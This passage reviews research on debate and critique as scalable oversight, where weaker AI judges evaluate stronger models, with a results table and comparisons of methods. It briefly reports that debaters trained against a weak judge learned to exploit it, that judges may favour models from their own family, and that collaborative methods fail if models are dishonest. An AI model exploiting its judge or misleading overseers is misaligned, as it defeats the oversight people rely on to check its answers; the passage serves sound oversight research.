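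Debate compared less favorably with having judges answer the questions themselves. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped most of the judges, but judges did better still when they could read the article. When the judge and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse.

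The results were more encouraging when one side could choose which answer to defend. A single adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but it also rejected some right ones.

Newer work gives a clearer idea of when a weak judge benefits from a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution and a second copy of the model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

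| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Reasoning puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

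In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of correct verdicts that included such a check fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. With only five pairings, this explanation of why some succeeded is tentative.

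Another approach has the models try to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let each model adopt the other's answer after identifying the point on which they disagreed. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method. After standard debates they reached 49.2%, about the same as picking a side at random. The gains were largest for judges much weaker than the models. But when the models agree, the judge mostly accepts their answer, so the result depends on the models' honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that both this method and standard debate are vulnerable if they don't.

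AI judges may also be poor stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title, so debate might still work with human judges even if it fails with weak AI ones.

None of the debate experiments above trained the debaters to win, and the judge's errors are most dangerous during such training. Early results are mixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy stayed at its peak with debate training but declined with training on a plain AI judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites another 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

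Kenton and colleagues gave five debaters Elo ratings based on how often they persuaded the judge. Stronger models generally rated higher, and debaters did better when they defended the correct answer. But the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities suggested, possibly because they preferred debaters from their own family. It makes more sense to rank models by how many of their answers the judge accepts after a critic has challenged them than by how many debates they win. The critic should be the same for every model, and preferably not closely related to any of them, since it may overlook mistakes that it would make itself.
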